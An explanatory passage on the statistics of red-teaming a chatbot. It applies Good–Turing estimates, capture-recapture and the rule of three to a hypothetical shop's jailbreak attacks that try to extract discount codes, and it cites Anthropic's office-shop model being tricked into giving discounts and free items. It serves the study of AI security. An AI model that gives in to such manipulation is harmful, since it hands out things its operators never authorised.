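A developer can't list the attacks that nobody has thought of, but can sometimes estimate how often new ones will turn up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for this kind of problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose the kettle shop has collected 1,000 real attacks and sorted them by tactic, and 40 of the tactics appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

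Chance that the next attack uses a new tactic ≈ tactics seen once / attacks = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

This works because it amounts to treating each of the 1,000 attacks in turn as if it had arrived last. Its tactic would have been new if none of the other 999 attacks used it, which is true of 40 attacks. On average, the method slightly overestimates the chance that the next attack will use a new tactic, by at most 1/n for n attacks.

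*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) and *STADS* (2018) apply the same idea to software faults. *STADS* borrows statistics that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. *Assurances in Software Testing* points out that if no test has revealed an error, the Good–Turing figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test will, since an error would be something new.

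The kettle shop's 4% is a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the method's average squared error can be as high as about 0.61/n, where n is the number of attacks. With 1,000 attacks, that means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points in the worst case. A formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which adapts the method to study why models make up facts, guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 16 points. The shop would need about 64,000 attacks to lower that limit to two points.

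The estimate also depends on how the shop defines a tactic. If posing as a student and posing as a teacher count as different tactics, more tactics will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Some people send the same jailbreak prompt many times, and counting every copy as a separate attack would lower the estimate, making new tactics look rarer among attackers than they are. The shop could instead count each tactic once per customer.

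Even a precise 4% wouldn't measure how dangerous the new tactics are or how many there are. A tactic used in more than 0.3% of attacks would probably have appeared in a sample of 1,000, so the missing 4% of attacks most likely use at least a dozen rarer tactics, and possibly hundreds.

To estimate the number, the shop could ask two teams to search for tactics separately. Suppose one finds 30, the other finds 40 and 20 are on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's tactics, so it may also have found two thirds of all tactics. That would make 60 in total, of which the teams have found 50. But this assumes the teams work independently and every tactic is equally easy to find. If both teams learned from the same forums and 28 tactics were on both lists, the same calculation would give only about one missed tactic.

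### What can a test with no failures show?

A chatbot that withstands every attack in a suite may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as an upper limit with 95% confidence, which they call the rule of three. If none of the kettle shop's 1,000 attacks gets a code, the true failure rate for attacks like those is probably below 0.3%.

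Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding none doesn't prove a treatment is free of them, and that researchers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The same question applies to a suite's judge. If the kettle shop's judge detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.6%. If it can't detect changed order dates as a failure, a thousand clean results put no limit on how often they happen.

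*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, explains that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 50 of the shop's 1,000 attacks are in Tanglish and none succeeds, the upper limit for Tanglish attacks is about 6%. Regulators also use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, because rates based on patients' reports are unreliable. This can overstate how common a side effect is, since 3/n is the highest plausible rate and the real one may be far lower.

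The limit is also higher when a few authors write many attacks each. The 200 attacks by ten authors in the earlier example were equivalent to about 42 independent ones, so if none succeeded, the limit would be roughly 7% instead of 1.5%.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

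1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a month would have about ten such failures a month.

The team suggests sampling more heavily from conversations in which serious misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for this when calculating the overall rate. Suppose a filter could find the 1% of conversations that contain 90% of these failures. A million conversations from that group would contain nine failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 8,000. But building the filter requires knowing what makes a conversation risky. Williams and colleagues also warn that this approach may not be enough for risks that come from new abilities, because the model may have no chance to use them in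 old conversations.

### Whose attacks do the estimates describe?

These calculations apply only to the population sampled. Suppose the kettle shop's writers used each of their 12 tactics many times. No tactic would appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack uses a new tactic would be zero. That may be accurate for the writers' next attack, but it doesn't predict what customers will do. Similarly, finding no failures on authored attacks limits the failure rate only for attacks written like those.

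Recorded attacks are a better basis for a forecast if customers stay much the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* says past queries are hopefully representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggests small trials with real users before a full release. It also suggests updating the forecast as new evidence arrives during use, which would help with gradual changes.

Adaptive attackers create a harder problem because they change the population on purpose. If the shop blocked every tactic it had seen, a customer's next successful attack would have to use a new one, so the chance of a new tactic would be 100%, not 4%. Even when the rule of three gives a correct limit, the system may still be vulnerable to attackers. If one conversation in 100,000 contained an odd wording that got a code, a random sample of 10,000 would probably miss it. The shop would correctly conclude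 that fewer than three conversations in 10,000 lead to a lost code, but someone who knew the wording could still get a code every time.

Software testers have studied a milder version of this problem. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs to find faults in other software, and some fuzzers change what they try after each discovery. *STADS* reports that these changes distorted the estimates greatly early on, but less as discoveries became rarer. The estimates were also a fairly good guide to other runs of similar length with the same program, fuzzer and starting inputs. A chatbot's attackers have no reason to keep any of these fixed, and every change to the chatbot's defences encourages them to start exploring again.

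Anthropic saw something like this in its office shop. Better instructions helped the model stop giving unwise discounts. Employees also grew tired of asking for them, largely, Anthropic says, because they had moved on to other tricks. When employees lost interest in those, the company let *Wall Street Journal* reporters attack the model in their own newsroom, and the reporters also found ways to get things for free.
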